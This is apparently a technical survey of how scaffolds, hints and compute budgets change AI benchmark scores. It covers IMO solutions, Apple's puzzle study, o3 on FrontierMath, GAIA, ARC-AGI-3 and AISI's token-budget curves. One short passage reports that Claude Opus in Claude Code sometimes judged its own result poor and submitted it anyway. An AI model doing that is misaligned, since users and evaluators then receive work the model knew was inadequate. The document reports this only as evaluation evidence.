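In the first two versions of their paper, Huang and Yang gave the model hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They argued that such general advice only narrows the search. But the reference solution to Problem 1 quoted by Epoch AI uses induction to reduce the general case to a small one, a step models tended to struggle with. No publicly available model had solved that problem in MathArena's evaluation. In the third version, Huang and Yang removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and obtained solutions to both problems using more computing, though they did not state how much. This shows that the model could solve both problems without the hints, but not how much computing the hints had saved.

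Grading was also open to dispute. Huang and Yang published the full proofs so others could check them, but in August 2025 Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified the result and that the attempt was not preregistered (announced with its rules beforehand). The two scores were also calculated differently. MathArena averaged four answers and gave partial credit, whereas Huang and Yang counted the problems for which their procedure eventually produced a complete solution. They solved five of six problems, which would earn 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%, but they give their result as about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 points.

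MathArena provided better evidence by running Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The model scored 94.5% with the procedure, which would have placed it third among the 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed it 92nd. The 36.8-point difference is a real elicitation gap, since an outside team ran the same model on the same problems. The gap still combines the effects of the procedure's design and its extra computing, because Huang and Yang report no comparison with equal computing.

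The procedure also removed the differences between models' scores on the Olympiad. In MathArena's evaluation, Grok-4 had scored 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. With the procedure, both solved the same five problems as Gemini, and all three models failed Problem 6. This is partly because the problem set had a large gap in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 on his difficulty scale and Problem 6 at 50. The contest therefore could not distinguish a model that could just solve the first five problems from a much stronger one that still could not solve Problem 6.

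### Apple's puzzles and the replies

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes large enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models had no tools and had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

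The models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to near zero at around eight disks. Near that point they also began to reason less, though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the collapse came mainly from the test's design.

Some of Lawsen's objections were valid. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left together. The original test included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. A model that recognised this still scored zero. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the versions with fewer than six pairs. Their conclusion barely changed, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes 11 moves.

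Another flaw was in Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest solution, although the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort. The prompt printed in the revised Apple paper asks only for a sequence of moves. Lawsen did not test how much the original wording lowered the scores.

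The output limit was a problem only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens to write. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take about 82,000, which exceeds it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit cannot easily explain why models failed on eight-disk puzzles, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

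Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models were abbreviating their answers. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 required moves. A model that was only abbreviating should make correct moves until it stops, so abbreviation probably does not explain those failures.

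The scoring rule makes the decline look more sudden than it may be. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes an n-disk puzzle with probability q^(2^n − 1). At 99% accuracy per move, that is about 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A model with a constant 1% error rate per move would therefore appear to collapse as disks are added. This cannot explain the River Crossing results, where the same error rate would give a 90% chance of completing 11 moves.

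Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving a figure, and acknowledges that the budget did not allow enough trials for a reliable estimate. The experiment was not a re-run of Apple's test, because writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake.

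Shojaee and colleagues had tested part of this difference by including the algorithm in the prompt. Performance did not improve, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. That result is compatible with Lawsen's, because the models could know how to solve the puzzle and still be unable to carry out the solution reliably in text.

Letting the model run its program, while still requiring it to submit the full list of moves, would change the elicitation but not the task or the grading. Shojaee and colleagues rejected this option because they wanted to test reasoning without outside help, which is reasonable for a claim about what models can work out by themselves. But an evaluator who wanted to know what somebody could accomplish with the model would have little reason to withhold a code interpreter, and the Apple scores are weak evidence on that question.

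### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created and administered by Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own, lower result on 18 April 2025. Dataconomy (2025) gives that result as 10%.

| | OpenAI's announcement | Epoch AI's test |
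|---|---|---|
| Score | 25% | about 10% |
| Model | o3 before its release | released o3 |
| Computing | not clearly stated | a released setting |
| Problems | 180, November 2024 version | 290, February 2025 version |

Statements quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* indicate that the public o3 differed from the one tested before release. ARC Prize, which had tested a pre-release o3 on its own puzzles, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ from those shown in December. OpenAI's December chart included a second score of about 7%, possibly from a single attempt, and this score is much closer to Epoch AI's result.

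The change in problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new problems would still score 15.5%. The rest of the drop would have to come from the model, the compute, the rest of the set-up or chance. But if Epoch AI had replaced many of the old problems, the new set could explain more of the drop.

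Readers also had reason to want an independent test because OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained OpenAI's access to the data when it announced the partnership. This arrangement is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

Because so much changed at once, the 15-point drop is not an elicitation gap, unlike the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which came from one model in two harnesses. OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the model and set-up it used, but it was too high for the product that customers received. The announcement also raised expectations. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office recalls that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, expected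 o3 to win an Olympiad gold easily because of the 25% score.

### Which re-runs people publish

As with the security cases, a successful re-run proves that a higher score was possible, but if the team made several changes at once, it doesn't show which one raised the score.

A collection of published re-runs cannot establish how common large gaps between original and re-run scores are. A team that spends weeks on a new scaffold and gains one point has little to report, and leaderboards draw attention to the best entries. Suppose 40 teams each re-run one evaluation, and 10 find a large gap while 30 find almost none. If all 10 large gaps are published but only 3 of the other results are, readers will see large gaps in 10 of 13 re-runs, or 77%, when the true rate is 25%. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones, but selective publication probably makes large gaps look more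 common than they are.

Researchers are more likely to report that a change made no difference when that result supports their argument. Shojaee and colleagues had reason to report that supplying the algorithm did not help, because the result strengthened their case for a limit in the models. Someone trying to show that a model was under-elicited would have had less reason to publish it.

The size of a published gap also depends on how many people have tried to raise the score. On Cybench, a set of security tasks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 55% for January 2026 with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation. That gap is 11 points, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because far less effort had gone into eliciting good performance on Cybench. If so, the smaller gap is not evidence that models were already close to their best on Cybench.

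## Experiments that change only the scaffold

A controlled experiment can isolate the scaffold's effect by running the same model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. This is difficult because a scaffold affects nearly every part of a run. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares scaffolds on medical tasks while holding fixed the tasks, the exact model version, the serving software, the context window, the time limit and the random seeds. It counts a different tool as a change of scaffold because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input.

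### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The test used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each. Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. The scaffolds were:

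- ReAct, the basic single-agent loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one copy of the model plans, another carries out the plan with tools, and a third checks the answer and may ask for more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then receives the plan and carries it out.

The scaffold gap is a model's accuracy in its best scaffold minus its accuracy in its worst. Many of the Claude models' attempts ended early because Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's published software could not read. Starace counts those attempts as wrong in the primary analysis and leaves them out of a "robust" analysis. The table gives Level 2 accuracy in per cent, with the robust figure in brackets where it differs.

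| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Scaffold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) | 14.0 (27.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) | 9.7 (22.1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) | 20.2 (26.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

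Starace's headline result is the 28-point gap for Opus, twice the 14-point gap in the primary analysis. With Planner-Actor-Rater, 43 of Opus's 258 attempts hit the fault. The primary analysis counts all 43 as failures. The headline result leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, about 84% of the time. The fault tended to appear after the scaffold had removed older web addresses from the model's context, which happens in long attempts. Long attempts are probably more common on hard questions, so the true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

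Unequal tools are a bigger problem. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the scaffold's structure with the effect of its tools. Starace regards the comparison between the two planning scaffolds as free of this problem because they had the same tools. For Opus at Level 2, the difference between those two is 4.3 points in the primary analysis and 1.3 in the robust one, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. So nearly all of Opus's gap comes from the comparison with ReAct, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it the tools caused.

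In the clean comparison, changing the scaffold's structure affected two models in opposite directions. Haiku scored 20 points lower with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. An evaluator who tested only Gemini would have recommended the scaffold that did worst with Haiku.

Starace predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps. At Level 1, the robust figures for the Claude models fit this prediction, falling from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, Opus has the largest gap of the three. The prediction was rejected in a statistical model of both levels together. Starace offers two explanations, which the data cannot distinguish. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused when the questions are hard, or strong models may have too little room to improve at Level 1, where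 Opus already scored 83% with ReAct.

The gap between the best and worst scores also cannot be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. Judging from the reported uncertainty, three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 4 points for GPT-5.5. The observed gaps for GPT-5.5 were 3.8 points at Level 1 and 5.8 at Level 2, and no pair of scaffolds differed significantly.

Higher resource use does not explain the gains from planning. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine for Planner-Actor-Rater and six for planner-then-executor. It also produced roughly 65% more output text than planner-then-executor, yet it was the least accurate scaffold for four of the five models. Differences in the scaffolds' tools may also explain part of the gap in tool calls, since finding a page can take several calls with a browser but only one with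 a search.

The study has other weaknesses. Starace switched off reasoning mode for every model to save money, contrary to the registered plan, so the results may not apply to normal use of these models. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished without an error, and all the missing ones belong to Claude models. Starace also worked alone, so the two planning scaffolds reflect one person's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that scaffolds affect models differently, but the 28-point figure is a weak estimate of how much scaffold structure matters.

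### Scaffold work that gained little

In March 2024, METR compared the effect of scaffold work with that of the developer's own training. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it had kept out of its scaffold development. The base model, trained only to continue text, solved 5% of them in a basic scaffold. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools (post-training), solved 30% in the same scaffold. METR then spent what it called "nontrivial effort" on the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and finally had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them. Together these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

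The gain from post-training was about three times as large as the gain from METR's scaffold, and comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate scaffold. METR may have overestimated the gain from post-training because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may have underestimated the gain from scaffolding because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service and did not try many known techniques. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold could still lower the score.

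These models are long out of date, but METR found something similar in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Critics of its time-horizon estimates had argued that its general-purpose scaffolds must understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. METR had already measured Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model suggest several actions before each step and other copies rate them. To test the criticism, a METR researcher ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

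METR compared the time horizons by bootstrapping, which resamples the results at random many times to imitate repeating the experiment. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what one would expect if there were no difference. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The researcher tried to give the products a fair chance by adding messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left, reading transcripts of tasks where the products did much worse, and re-scoring correct answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Opus still seemed to be improving in Claude Code when its budget of 8 million tokens ran out, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed.

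METR replied to the critics that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work, whereas METR's tasks run without human input. The transcripts fit this explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user. Opus in Claude Code sometimes completed its to-do list, identified the result as poor, and submitted it anyway.

The baselines were also strong, because METR compared each product with whichever of its two default scaffolds seemed to work better with the product's model. Preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a moderate difference. The researcher thought that small changes, such as a prompt that discouraged giving up early, might make agents in Claude Code and Codex moderately better.

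*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three openly available models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds, and reports that the choice of scaffold had a small effect. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%.

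Those shares look tiny because so much of the variation in single runs comes from the task and chance. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, so a share of 0.3% means the scaffolds' average scores had a standard deviation of at most √(0.003 × 0.25), or 2.7 percentage points. The same calculation gives at most 8.2 points for the models. The scaffold had a much larger effect on one model's token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, one of the scaffolds with more tools, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three.

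### Memory and control in ARC-AGI-3

The gap is far larger on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same non-public games, 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Each was the best score in its harness, and the two came from different reasoning settings. With the same setting in both harnesses, the gap was 36 points at "max", 45 at "high" and 81 at "low".

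Extra computing cannot explain the difference, because the harness that preserves reasoning cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and setting that the model solved in both harnesses. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 96.7% in that harness, well above its best score in the standard one. The standard harness probably lowers scores because it discards the model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI had already found to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains its models with their past reasoning available, so the standard harness removes something the model has learned to rely on.

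Reports of the result often overlooked the change of harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The two models differ by 55 points in the standard harness, and the other 37 points of the 92-point gap come from Astra's change of harness and reasoning setting.

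In other experiments on the same games, better scores came with higher costs. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) used an agent built on Codex that could write programs and keep files. The baseline prompt told the model to continue until it had completed the task. A "stop-and-report" version told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. A script answered these reports without any human input. It reminded the model of its goal, suggested rereading the task description, and told it to carry on.

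Rodionov then added one feature specific to these games. The script restarted any game that ended in failure, and the prompt forbade the model to restart games itself. The task description already included instructions on when to restart, so this added no information about the rules. A fourth agent, which Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3, also organised the records by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked.

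The table shows mean percentage scores on the 25 public games, with token use in brackets, in millions of tokens weighted roughly by price. Completing levels in few actions compared with human players raises the score.

| Model and reasoning setting | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Designed for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
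| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

Scores and costs rise together in every row, so Rodionov cannot tell whether the scaffolds helped because the model used its information better or because it did more computing. Higher scores may also cause higher spending, since an agent that reaches more levels plays more of the game.

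The individual figures give some reason to doubt that computing explains all of the improvement. With GPT-5.6 Sol at "xhigh", the stop-and-report instruction added 6.5 points and raised the cost by less than 2%. With GPT-5.5 at "high", it added 7.3 points but raised the cost by about half. Scripted restarts then tripled GPT-5.5's cost at that setting. Each mean comes from only two or three passes through the games, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Running the baseline agent with the same budget as the others would be a better test.

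Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3. It also raised scores on a set of maze games not used in its design, in seven of eight comparisons and by up to 5.2 points. It had no clear effect on practical command-line tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.25.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games show how much the set-up can matter on this benchmark. At its "max" setting, the model scored 89.6% in Rodionov's baseline agent and 38.3% in OpenAI's improved harness. The comparison is not controlled, because Rodionov, as well as letting the model write programs, gave it a written description of the objective and controls and each game screen as both text and an image.

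### Comparing gains across benchmarks

A gain of 10 percentage points can mean very different things on two benchmarks, so researchers need another scale to compare scaffolds tested on different tasks. Davidson and colleagues, who expressed gains as multiples of training computing, call their scale the compute-equivalent gain. Let P(C) be the score of a plain model trained with an amount of computing C, and let P⁺(C) be the score of the same model with the enhancement. The gain is the number g for which

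P(gC) = P⁺(C).

Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds b points to the score. An enhancement that adds d points is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by g = 10^(d/b). On a benchmark where b is 20, a scaffold that adds 10 points is equivalent to about 3.2 times the training compute. On a benchmark where b is 40, the same 10 points are equivalent to only about 1.8 times. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains of more than fivefold, and a fivefold gain would be about 14 points on the first benchmark and 28 on the second.

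METR's 2024 study used a rougher version of this idea when it compared its gains with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Its 8-point improvement was about a third the size of that step. METR noted that it may have overstated the step because it developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The measure requires a series of models that differ only in training compute, and developers rarely release such a series. It also fails when no plausible amount of training would produce the same score. For example, a model without web access cannot look up yesterday's news however long its developer trained it, so the gain from a search tool on such a question has no finite value. The value of g for an enhancement also varies between models. Switching from ReAct to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's accuracy at Level 1 of GAIA from 46% to 23%, which would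 make g less than one, but raised Gemini's accuracy at Level 2 from 69% to 86%.

### Why some comparisons find large gaps and others none

Gaps tend to be large when the weaker scaffold lacks something the task requires. Astra needed to remember what it had learned about a game, and the standard harness made this difficult. The scaffolds METR compared in 2026 all let the model run commands, read the results and continue for millions of tokens, so none of them lacked anything essential. The same is true of the three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

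Scaffolds can also lead a model to use a less effective approach. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines this on CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published research results. When something failed, agents either repaired the existing code or rewrote it. On the 26 tasks where agents tried both, repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents in Codex chose repairs 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent, the less accurate scaffold.

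The same study shows that two scaffolds can have similar average scores while succeeding at different tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solvable in at least one of the scaffolds, so picking the best scaffold for each task would have given a score of 100%. That figure is too high as a practical estimate, because nobody knows the best scaffold in advance and because picking the best of several runs inflates scores through luck.

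Stronger models may appear less sensitive to the scaffold only because they score close to the top of the scale. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software. Across scaffolds, GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.6% to 53.6%, while the range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is only 73.2% to 77.6%. These figures come from different teams, and the last range combines two models. Even in a controlled experiment, a narrower range would be hard to interpret. In Rodionov's table, the agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 beats the baseline by 25.6 points with GPT-5.5 at "high" and by only 8.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol at "max". But as a share of the points the baseline missed, the gain grows from 35% to 79%.

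The choice of tasks also matters. METR found that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no advantage on METR's own tasks, but *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, the same model scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Claude Code may suit that kind of work better, although the two runs may also have differed in budget or other settings.

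Some reported gaps are mostly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on simulated customer-service tasks in which only the scaffold changed between runs. GPT-4o's score ranged from 40% to 67%, but each score came from only 15 tasks, so the highest and lowest scores differed by four tasks. When the researchers repeated one run with the same setup, two of the 15 results changed. They therefore present the figures as estimates and do not claim a statistically significant effect.

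### Whether model rankings hold

An evaluator who only wants to know which of several models is best might not mind if a scaffold changes every score, as long as the order stays the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) is sometimes cited as evidence that the order does stay the same. Starace, for example, summarises it as finding that rank order remains stable while scores shift. Ndzomga used results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, to test whether an agent's results on a small selection of tasks could predict its score on the full set. The predictions were much less accurate for agents whose scaffold had been left out of the data used to choose the tasks, with the share of variance explained falling from as high as 0.90 to 0.65. But the selection still put about 90% of pairs of these agents in the right order.

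This is useful for anyone who wants to run a leaderboard cheaply, but it does not show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. Each agent in the study is a model and its scaffold. A good model in a bad scaffold will rank low on both the selected tasks and the full set, so the selected tasks predict its rank correctly even though that rank understates the model's capability.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested the stability of model rankings directly, mainly with results from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They separated the variation in success into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. A scaffold that helps every model equally changes all the scores and leaves the order alone. The order changes when particular models benefit more from particular scaffolds. If σ²_M is the variance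 between models that persists across scaffolds, and σ²_MA is the variance from such special matches, then with very many tasks the correlation between the model scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA).

Hardy and colleagues call this correlation inter-scaffold reliability, and their version of the formula also accounts for the limited number of tasks. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, so the ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another fairly well on some benchmarks and barely at all on others. Rankings of complete systems, with each model kept in its own scaffold, were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. This fits Ndzomga's result, which also concerned complete systems. Most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are uncertain.

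Starace's Level 2 results show how the ranking of models can change with the scaffold. In the robust analysis, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate with ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with planner-then-executor. Haiku came last with all three. In the primary analysis, GPT-5.5 led with the first two scaffolds, and Opus never led. The top three models were often close enough for chance to affect their order, but Haiku was far behind.

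Changing the scaffold can change how models rank in tests of behaviour as well as capability. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports how well four models complied with rules of conduct for banks. One of them, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it could reach the rules only through a search tool, at 82.1%. The models' scores were close here too, so their exact order is uncertain.

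Adding tasks does little to solve this problem. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking based on n scaffolds can't exceed σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n). If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1 on the benchmarks they studied.

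## Experiments that change only the computing budget and the number of attempts

In several of the scaffold comparisons, the scaffold that scored higher also used more tokens, so we cannot tell whether better design or extra computing raised the score. Researchers can isolate the effect of computing by keeping the same scaffold and changing only how long the model may work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind at the AI Security Institute (AISI).

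### One scaffold with much larger budgets

The experiment covered six models, three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (12 public problems), Humanity's Last Exam and the hard part of HealthBench. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, graders compare a model's medical advice with criteria written by doctors.

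All six models used the same ReAct scaffold, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When a run's history exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a separate model classified three or more consecutive answers as equivalent.

Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold responded to every answer with "Your answer has been saved". In the other, the model received oracle feedback from the scaffold, which showed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. A run with oracle feedback ended at the first fully correct answer.

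McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These results cover a different set of models. The models always received oracle feedback and could use up to 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on The Last Ones.

### Reading a cumulative success curve

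A cumulative success curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens. For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it never does, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first does so. The run's own curve is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the cumulative curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose a model makes five runs at one task with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and two fail. The curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator can therefore read off what a smaller cap would have given without paying for more runs. This assumes that a run with the smaller cap would have gone the same way until it stopped, which may be wrong if the scaffold tells the model how much budget remains.

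If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counts as flat if g is below 1 percentage point. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising even if the last doubling added only 0.3 points. By this measure, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap.

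A flat curve is harder to interpret, because runs can end before they reach the cap. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and none used up its 10 million tokens. The curve is therefore flat because the models stopped producing new answers, and a scaffold that prompted them to try something else might have raised their scores. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off, probably for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

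The number of runs behind a curve can also change along its length. In a chart that AISI published for The Last Ones, Opus 4.5 has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. A bend near such a point may come from averaging fewer runs.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each cap with the score at the budget that published evaluations typically allow. The last column of this table converts their average gains to gains per tenfold increase in tokens by dividing each one by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which tokens increased.

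| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

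Scores on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath rise at roughly similar rates per tenfold increase in the token budget. The gain on Terminal-Bench was much smaller, but its budget rose by only 37%, while the budget on FrontierMath rose tenfold. HealthBench is the clear exception, with almost no gain from a budget 625 times as large.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. On both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains also varied between models by almost as much as the average gain on each benchmark.

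The typical budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates. Their leaderboards limit time or the number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens their own runs had used when those limits would have applied. The estimates range from 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and from 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-bench Pro, and the reported gains are measured from the top of each range. For Terminal-Bench, the top corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median task allows 15 minutes, so a standard evaluation stops far below 7.3 million tokens on most tasks.

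This explains an apparent contradiction with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research. The post reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. One million is near the bottom of both ranges, so the post's comparison includes gains that the paper's figures of 1.3 and 0.3 points leave out.

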